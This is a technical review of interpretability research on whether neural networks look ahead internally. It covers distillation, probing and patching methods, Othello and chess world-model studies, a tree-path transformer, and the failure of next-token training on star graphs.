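# Evidence of internal look-ahead in neural networks trained by prediction or distillation

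## Training by prediction, and the tests for look-ahead

A neural network looks ahead when it represents a possible future move or word and uses it to choose the present one. Ordinary chess programs do this explicitly, by trying out moves on an internal board, and a language model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Some networks also appear to look ahead within a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output with no text written or moves tried out in between. Several of these networks learned purely by prediction, with training that scored them only on the next output.

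Working out what comes later can still improve a prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave language models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word after it. A network that has already worked out "accountant" has a reason to choose "an". The dependence is stronger in chess, where a sacrifice is a good move only because of what follows it.

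Good answers alone do not show how a network reached them, however. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues point out that a network could learn to favour knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) from their geometry on the current board, without representing the later capture. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can write a rhyming poem. It can plan, choosing the rhyme word early and writing towards it, or improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Both can produce the same couplet, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

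### What the training rewards

A language model learns from existing text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that follows in the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 3.0 when q is 0.05. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the average loss. Move predictors for board games can learn from game records in the same way, with moves in place of tokens.

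During this training, the network predicts each word from the true preceding words, regardless of what it would have written itself, which weakens the incentive to plan. If it gives "an" too low a probability, it is penalized for that error only at that word. It then predicts the next word with "an" already in place, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen cite this as one possible reason why planning develops late in language models, and suggest that training on a model's own output may encourage planning more strongly.

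Distillation replaces the recorded answer with the output of another system. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the term for training a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one or of a group of networks, the teacher. If the teacher gives option i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the student's loss is the cross-entropy

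C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's raw score for option i is simply qᵢ − pᵢ, so training keeps pushing until the student matches the teacher on every option, including the bad ones.

The probabilities a teacher gives to bad options also carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The same holds for moves. Suppose a teacher gives three legal moves the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that matches them has a loss of 0.80, while a student that swaps the last two has a loss of 0.87. If the training target were only the best move, both students would have the same loss, 0.36.

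A student can also learn more than its training examples show. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to classify handwritten digits without showing it any 3s. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed how a 3 differs from them.

Distillation is of interest for look-ahead when the teacher is a search program, which generates several possible futures, evaluates them and chooses between them. The student is then a policy network, which takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The chess network Leela, for instance, learned from the search output of an earlier model. The training data for such a student contain the position and the teacher's final output, but none of the lines the teacher searched. The student has to reproduce in one forward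 pass a result that took the teacher many. But the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so a student that searches internally and one that relies on a large stock of chess patterns would score the same if their outputs agreed.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers, its activations, for each position in the input. A position is a token in a language model, and one of the 64 squares of the board in Jenner and colleagues' chess network. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at any depth is the sum of the input encoding and everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

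Attention heads and small networks called MLPs do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the other positions, then copies in a mixture of their information according to those weights. A single weight can therefore be the channel by which information about one square reaches another. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In a typical language model, attention runs only backwards, so a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In the chess network, every square can receive information from every other square.

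This layout lets an experimenter choose a place where the network might represent a future move or word, such as one square after layer 10, and read or overwrite the vector there. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the network can compute in a forward pass. That limit is the same for every position, whereas a search program can keep running for as long as its clock allows.

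### Five claims of rising strength

Reports that a network "plans" or "searches" cover claims of very different strength, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A future item can be decoded. Something in the present activations allows an outside classifier to predict a later word or move. The evidence is accuracy on fresh examples, well above that of suitable controls.
2. The representation causes that item later. Removing or replacing it must change whether the item appears. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, and require the item to lie beyond the immediately next token.
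3. The representation also shapes the present choice. Changing it must alter what the network does now, in a way that fits the changed future. For text, Hanna and Ameisen's term is backward planning: the representation of the planned word also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it.
4. The network compares several futures. At least two alternatives must be present, each with some evaluation, and a change to one evaluation must be able to tip the choice. This is search in the proper sense.
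5. The choice serves a represented objective. The network must contain something that stands for what counts as a good outcome, and altering it must redirect the choice across many situations. A network of this sort is a learned optimizer.

A model can plan forward without planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing two words later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to help produce "is", but it probably doesn't, because "is" follows from the grammar whether or not the model has the answer.

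To test this distinction, Nainani and colleagues look for an internal feature that promotes some later word, suppress that feature, and let the model continue writing. They count the result as planning only if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output. If the suppression makes the model write nonsense, they record no verdict, because a broken sentence would also lack the later word.

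The second claim hardly applies to a chess policy network. The network outputs one move per forward pass and carries nothing over to the next pass, which starts from a new position. A representation of the third move can therefore matter only through its effect on the first. After decoding a future move, the chess experiments directly test whether its representation affects the present one. Jenner and colleagues state that they studied look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether their network compares lines.

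### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The experimenter records activations on many inputs, labels each with the fact of interest, such as the word the model went on to write, and trains the probe to predict the label, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and chooses the label with the largest sum.

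A successful probe shows that information about a future output is available in the activations, but not that the model has computed that output in advance. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the number three places ahead with perfect accuracy, even though the model only has to add two to the last number. Any activations that encode the current number contain enough information for the probe to calculate the later ones itself.

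Controls can narrow this gap. The most direct is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early demonstration of the method, even the untrained layers of an image classifier contained information that helped probes tell digits apart. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, concludes from several such results that probe scores should be compared with a random baseline. When Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find where the third move of a chess line would land, it reached 92% on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialized copy. This rules out a probe that solves the puzzle unaided from the raw board. It leaves open a subtler version of the counting problem, in which training has produced a rich description of the present position (which pieces are pinned,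 which squares are weak) and the probe infers the future move from it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the arbitrary one. On a part-of-speech task, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason for researchers to prefer simple probes.

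Controls of this kind do not show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a given linguistic property did not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property reliably.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a case that other researchers had interpreted as planning. They gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. They then replaced the activations at that token in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model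 they tested, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually still appeared. So although the probe could predict the animal from the activations at that token, those activations mostly did not determine the choice.

### Patching, ablation and steering

The replacement in the animal experiment is an instance of activation patching, the main method in this field. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and token positions produces a map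 of where the information is located. For a chess network, the two inputs can be board positions that differ by a single piece, and the map covers squares and layers.

Patching picks up only what differs between the two inputs. The prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre share a language and a sentence form, so patching between them does not reveal the components that deal with those. The altered input therefore determines what an experiment can find, and an experiment on look-ahead needs an alteration that matters because of its later consequences. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that both the way the input is altered and the measure of the effect can change the conclusions.

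Putting an activation from the altered run into the normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that neither result implies the other. Restoring A alone has no effect if the output also needs B, and damaging A alone has no effect if B is enough to produce the output. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

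Ablation sets part of a network's computation to zero to see what depends on it. It is simple and can target a single attention weight, but it removes everything that the part was carrying. Zero may also be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal use, in which case the damage is poor evidence of the part's function. Ablation can understate a component's effect too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when the main one fails, and cite a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

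Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to push its output towards something. The direction may come from a probe or from the average difference in activations between two sets of inputs. Steering is the causal method best suited to testing whether a future word shapes the words before it, because the experimenter can push towards a new final word and check whether the model changes the words leading up to it. But a strong enough push can produce effects through pathways the network does not ordinarily use, and Barez and colleagues advise treating successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

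Causal methods can also give misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard analyses, some of them causal, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the whole analysis on a randomized network as well and checking whether the effect is clearly larger in the trained one. Probing studies now often include such a control. Researchers can also check causal claims by making the same intervention where the hypothesis predicts no effect, such as on an unrelated square or a random feature.

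### Log odds

Jenner and colleagues measure how far an intervention changes the probability p of a move in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If an intervention lowers the log odds from 0 to −1, the odds fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the probability falls to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%.

The same drop means different things at different starting points:

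| Drop in log odds | From 50% to | From 90% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 85% |
| 1 | 27% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 2 | 12% | 55% |

A drop of 1 can overturn a close choice but leave a confident one unchanged. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean drop of 0.5 over many positions could come from a slight effect in all of them, or from a drop of 5 in one position out of ten and none in the rest.

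## Board states in Othello and chess move predictors

To look ahead in a board game, a network needs some representation of the current board. Leela, the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, receives the position as its input. Other move predictors receive only the moves played so far, so they would have to reconstruct the position themselves. If they do, they have learned a world model from next-move prediction alone. A world model is an internal representation of the state underlying a sequence, here the board position.

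### Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can alter squares far from where it lands, so the colour of a disc late in the game depends on many earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello games. Each token stood for the square played in one move. The vocabulary had 60 tokens because the four central squares are occupied from the start. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from 80% of a set of about 140,000 human championship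 games.

On new games, the synthetic version's most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues retrained it without games that began with one of the four possible first moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

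They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% for the synthetic version and 9.4% for the championship version. These stronger probes still misclassified about a quarter of squares on the random network, so their extra power alone does not explain the improvement.

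Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing it. They picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe reported a black disc there. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original value. They then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions the average count was 0.12, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. In another 1,000 cases they used positions that no legal game can reach, and the count fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because no training game could have contained those positions.

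### Squares as "mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the synthetic version of Othello-GPT and labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% when pieces were labelled black or white. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

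The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the product st is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of s and t has the same sign as st in all four cases, so if the network represents s and t separately, a linear probe can detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move but not whether it is black. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues' stronger probes succeeded.

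The relative coding also suits the task because, once the squares are "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network can use the same computation on every turn. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

Because the network encodes the board linearly, the encoded board can be edited by adding vectors to the network's activations. The "mine" direction for a square changes the owner of its disc, and the "empty" direction erases the disc. Nanda and colleagues repeated the earlier test with these additions. The average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting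 it for one such disc reduced the errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network represents changes to the board as well as the board itself, although these changes come from a move already played.

Othello-GPT does not rely only on its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. If it always worked out the position first, the position should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found cases where the moves were correct in an earlier layer than the position, and these became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board representation in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99 without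 the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate side by side.

The network is also least reliable in late positions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is far above the 0.01% error rate because it includes every illegal move, while the error rate counts only illegal first choices. They also trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square, but did not test whether the network uses that information.

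### A chess model trained on human games

Othello-GPT had done worse on every measure when trained on championship games than when trained on artificial, random ones. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen suspected that the championship collection was too small, and trained chess models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models predicted the written record of each game, which might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time.

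The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish 16, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. In a sample of 100 of its games, all differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games from memory.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square into one of 13 states, either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of piece from either side. The probes used the same relative coding as in Othello and reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on a randomly initialized network. To test whether the model used this internal board to choose moves, Karvonen erased a piece the model was about to move by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece, leaving the written record of the game unchanged.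 Across 5,000 positions, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, mainly because the model still moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also had side effects. In one example, erasing a pawn on c2 made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

Human games, unlike random games, involve players of different strength. Two players may choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen's probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network.

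This estimate also affected the model's play. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for weak players, and took the difference as a skill direction. Subtracting it lowered the model's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only slightly in ordinary games, to 72.3%, but raised it from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. A likely explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the model, which was trained to predict the next move, continues with weak moves even though it can play better. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

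### Local rules or one coherent model

Critics accept that probes can read the board but doubt that the networks contain an orderly model of the game. A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT described it as a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one example from that analysis. A neuron in an early layer becomes active if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then shifts the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong.

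Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically. They fitted a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then chose a particular line of discs that makes a square legal and set to zero the neurons whose trees included it. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8% of those where a different line did. The rules are therefore real and fairly specific, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network combines such rules with more distributed computation that their trees capture only in part.

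How much this counts against a world model depends on what a world model has to be. An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do the same. With eight layers, the network has to make many checks at once, and a large set of local rules may be an efficient way to do it. These rules are compatible with an internal board, since the neuron for A4 writes to the same board that the probes read, and neurons in layer 5 respond to patterns on it. The analysis counts against a single compact algorithm for Othello inside the network, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the board edits.

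*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a high rate of legal moves is weak behavioural evidence that a model tracks the board. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, but it will propose legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

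They proposed stricter tests based on whole sequences. The compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether every continuation the model accepts after one is also acceptable to it after the other. The distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the model recognizes the continuations that are legal on only one of them. In a third test they replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones, which they call detours, and counted the games that stayed legal to the end. The two versions of Othello-GPT came out very differently:

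| Test | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games with 1% detours | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games with 10% detours | 97% | 5% |

The model trained on synthetic games passes, so a collection of local rules can produce coherent behaviour. The model trained on championship games fails, but the compression score exaggerates its failure. The score is zero if even one continuation falls below 1% probability after one of the openings. In human games, two routes to the same position can also justify different predictions, because the earlier moves carry information about the players' skill. Karvonen's skill probe shows that a network can pick up this information. The failure on detours is harder to dismiss, because a network that tracks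 the board reliably should keep making legal moves after an odd one. Its cause may still be the small number of training games rather than the fact that humans played them.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained networks reuse the board when they learn something new. The researchers randomly labeled boards 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences leading to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did so in 70% of cases, and one with no Othello training did just as well. The trained networks tended to group together different boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often produced one with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the true board.

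Vafa and colleagues describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves. This is expected, because the training objective rewards representing the board only as far as it helps predict the next move. The result is about how networks learn new tasks and does not contradict the edits. A network can use its internal board to choose legal moves and still rely on other information, such as the order of the moves, when learning arbitrary labels from a few examples.

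*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the world-model reading. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. The models learned similar features of the board, which could be matched to the actual layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it does not show how reliably the models use it.

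In the most severe test so far, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) trained 24 models on six sets of chess games and had each play Black against an adversary. The adversary chose the legal moves that maximized the model's probability of an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves. A model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this adversary, and in 67% against an opponent playing at random.

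These figures count whole games, so they look worse than error rates per move. At Karvonen's rate of 99.8% legal moves, about one game in six would contain an illegal move if the model made 90 moves per game and its errors were independent. Still, an adversary would find no errors to exploit in a complete model of the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model depended on the board that the probe reads, this should have led it into illegal moves. The adversary caused illegal moves by the same model in only 54% of games, fewer than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board plays no causal role in the predictions. The apparent conflict with Karvonen's edits may come from the layers each study examined. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. Karvonen's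 single-layer edits to the smaller chess model worked best in layer 5, where 85.5% of moves were legal on the new board, and much less well in layer 8, the last, where 42.5% were. By the last layer a model may have finished using the board, and the probe could be reading a leftover copy with little influence on the predictions.

### What follows for look-ahead

None of these experiments tested for look-ahead. The probes decoded the current board position, and the edits changed the network's representation of it. Even the first of the five claims set out earlier requires information about a later move. A world model would be useful for look-ahead, but it is also useful for listing the legal moves.

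Look-ahead would not help the synthetic version of Othello-GPT predict the next move if every legal move in its training data was equally likely, as Nanda and colleagues describe. The best possible prediction would then give each of the k legal moves a probability of 1/k, for an average loss of ln k (2.08 for eight moves). The legal moves depend only on the current board, so knowing what could happen afterwards cannot lower this loss. However, Li and colleagues write that they sampled the end points of the game tree uniformly. Taken literally, this would favour moves with more possible continuations, and look-ahead could then improve predictions.

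Human games are different because the players look ahead. A network that worked out the moves a player had in mind would predict choices such as sacrifices more easily. This probably helps more in games between good players. For weaker players, the network would also have to estimate whether they are likely to see those moves, and a representation of skill could help with that.

An incentive to look ahead does not show that a network does so. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state contributed to a predicted move. In the model trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect from a network that predicts strategic play. But patterns on the current board, such as control of a corner, could explain this without look-ahead. Patterns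 could also explain the results from Karvonen's models. Beating a weak engine does not require look-ahead, and the skill direction could work by changing which familiar patterns the model follows. A similar objection applies to Leela.

The models' limited depth also makes long look-ahead less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. The internal board representation is most accurate at layer 12 of Karvonen's 16-layer model and layer 6 of the eight-layer model. If the network had to finish the board before working out later moves, it would have few layers left to do so. But it could start working them out from a partly correct board, as Othello-GPT sometimes does with legal moves.

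No published study appears to have tested a model trained on game transcripts for representations of future moves. Nainani and colleagues reviewed earlier work on look-ahead in game-playing networks, and their examples were Leela and an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. The two versions of Othello-GPT would suit such a test. Researchers could train a probe on each version's activations to predict the player's next-but-one move, and the synthetic version's results would show how much of any success comes from the current board alone.

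## A transformer trained to write paths through trees

When a network predicts a path through a tree, we can say exactly which future steps a good prediction depends on, which nobody can do for a record of human chess. A tree is a set of labelled nodes joined by one-way edges. It begins at a root, and exactly one edge leads into every other node. To write the route from the root to a given goal, the network must choose the branch at every fork that leads to the goal, which may be many edges further on.

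In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out most of the algorithm it learned. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two edges leaving each. The input listed the 15 edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf, a node with no edges leaving it. The model then wrote only the path, one node at a time.

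The model had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so memorization cannot explain the result.

### Climbing from the goal

The network works backwards from the goal to the root. This involves no choices because only one edge leads into a node, while several may lead out.

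In one example tree, the root A has two branches, A→B→C→D→E and A→X→Y. The goal is E, and the model has to choose between B and X. The steps are as follows.

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge into the position of its end, so the position for E now also holds D. It also copies the goal, E, into the last position of the input, where the model will make its prediction.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends at E and copies in its start, D.
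3. Layers 3, 4 and 5 repeat this operation and add C, B and A.

The last position now holds the whole chain from E up to A. The node just below A on that chain is B, so the model writes B. It then repeats the climb from the new position to choose the next node.

The first layer prepares, and each later layer climbs one edge. A network with L layers can therefore climb at most L − 1 edges this way, which is five for this model. Some paths in the 16-node trees are much longer.

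For those, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It uses positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Each register picks up a node in layer 1 and climbs from there. The last position then collects the pieces that overlap with its own. Suppose the first branch ran on from E to a goal at I, eight edges below the root, and two registers happened to start at F and C. In an idealized version, each position would hold these nodes:

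| After layer | Last position | Register starting at F | Register starting at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | F | C |
| 2 | I, H | F, E | C, B |
| 3 | I, H, G | F, E, D | C, B, A |
| 4 | I, H, G, F | F, E, D, C | C, B, A |
| 5 | I to C | no longer needed | C, B, A |
| 6 | I to A | no longer needed | no longer needed |

Without the registers, the last position would have reached only D by layer 6, which is not enough to determine whether D lies below B or below X.

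The registers come before the goal in the input, and attention in this model runs only backwards, so their starting points cannot depend on the goal. Each register usually starts from the same label in every tree, but switches to another if that label is a leaf or has not yet appeared. This is pre-caching, which means computing something early for use in later predictions. Because the registers work without the goal, a piece the model needs may be missing.

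The model also has a cruder fallback method. In the last two layers, each edge lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its start node, except that edges leaving the current node do not lower the scores of its children. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. But a child of the current node that has children of its own gets only the increase, so it scores higher than a child that is a dead end. Choosing the higher-scoring child is often a good guess when the goal is far away.

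### Testing the mechanism

Probes supported the description. A linear probe recovered a whole edge from the position of its end node with an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. Another probe recovered the stretches of path stored in the registers with a score of 0.93.

For causal evidence, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that makes only replacements which should do no harm if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should serve equally well. They measured how much of the model's performance survived such swaps as

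(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap and L_random is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. A score of 1 means that the swap did no damage. Scores were close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, the limit set by the number of layers. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still did little damage, but swaps in the last two made the model confidently wrong. Those two layers do something other than climb when the goal is far away.

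A second experiment replaced the activations at the register positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The registers thus begin to matter at about the distance where simple climbing can no longer reach the goal, which supports the account. The registers did not explain every prediction on long paths. When the researchers repeated the scrubbing but left the registers and the fallback method intact in the last two layers, they recovered most of the performance across all path lengths.

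These results support the third of the five claims set out earlier, that the network represents nodes further along the path and uses them to choose the next one. They do not show that it searches, because the input specifies the goal and each step of the climb follows the only edge available, so the network never has to compare routes. Its fallback method compares a node's children, but only by whether they are dead ends.

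The analysis covers one trained network and only inputs that listed edges in order from the leaves up to the root. The tokens also made the task easier, since each node had one token for starting an edge and another for ending one.

### The star graph

The same kind of training failed on a task that seems easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model receives the shuffled edges, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has a single edge leading on.

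They trained two transformers, one of them the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs for each size of star. All three models were at best about as accurate as choosing an arm at random, even on new graphs of the same shape as the training graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the experiment with stars of several sizes and again found accuracy at chance.

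Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the training on correct previous tokens described earlier. Suppose the correct path is S, P, Q, R, T. When the model predicts Q, P is already in its input, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at P. The same method works for R and T, so the model can fit every node except P without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

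To confirm that the models had learned the trick, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first node. In all but the widest stars, the models followed the arm from that node to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

That leaves the network only one token, P, from which to learn everything else. Predicting P takes a chain of operations, each of which finds the node that precedes the one just found, and a mistake anywhere in the chain gives an arbitrary answer. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations would work. Getting three steps right would lower the loss no more than getting none right, so gradient descent would have no partial success to build on. This argument assumes that the network has to find each operation separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge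 that the same operation repeats here, which could make the search much easier.

In a control experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first node, so there were no later nodes on which it could use the shortcut. It still performed at chance, so removing the shortcut is not enough for the model to find the solution. The shortcut does harm because it lets the model predict the rest of the path without learning the intermediate steps it could have learned from those nodes.

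Two changes to the training repaired the failure, at least in part. One replaced the correct previous nodes with uninformative dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The other reversed the path, so that the model wrote the goal first and the centre last. For GPT-2 Large the accuracies were:

| Star graph | Chance | Standard training | Dummy tokens | Reversed path |
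|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
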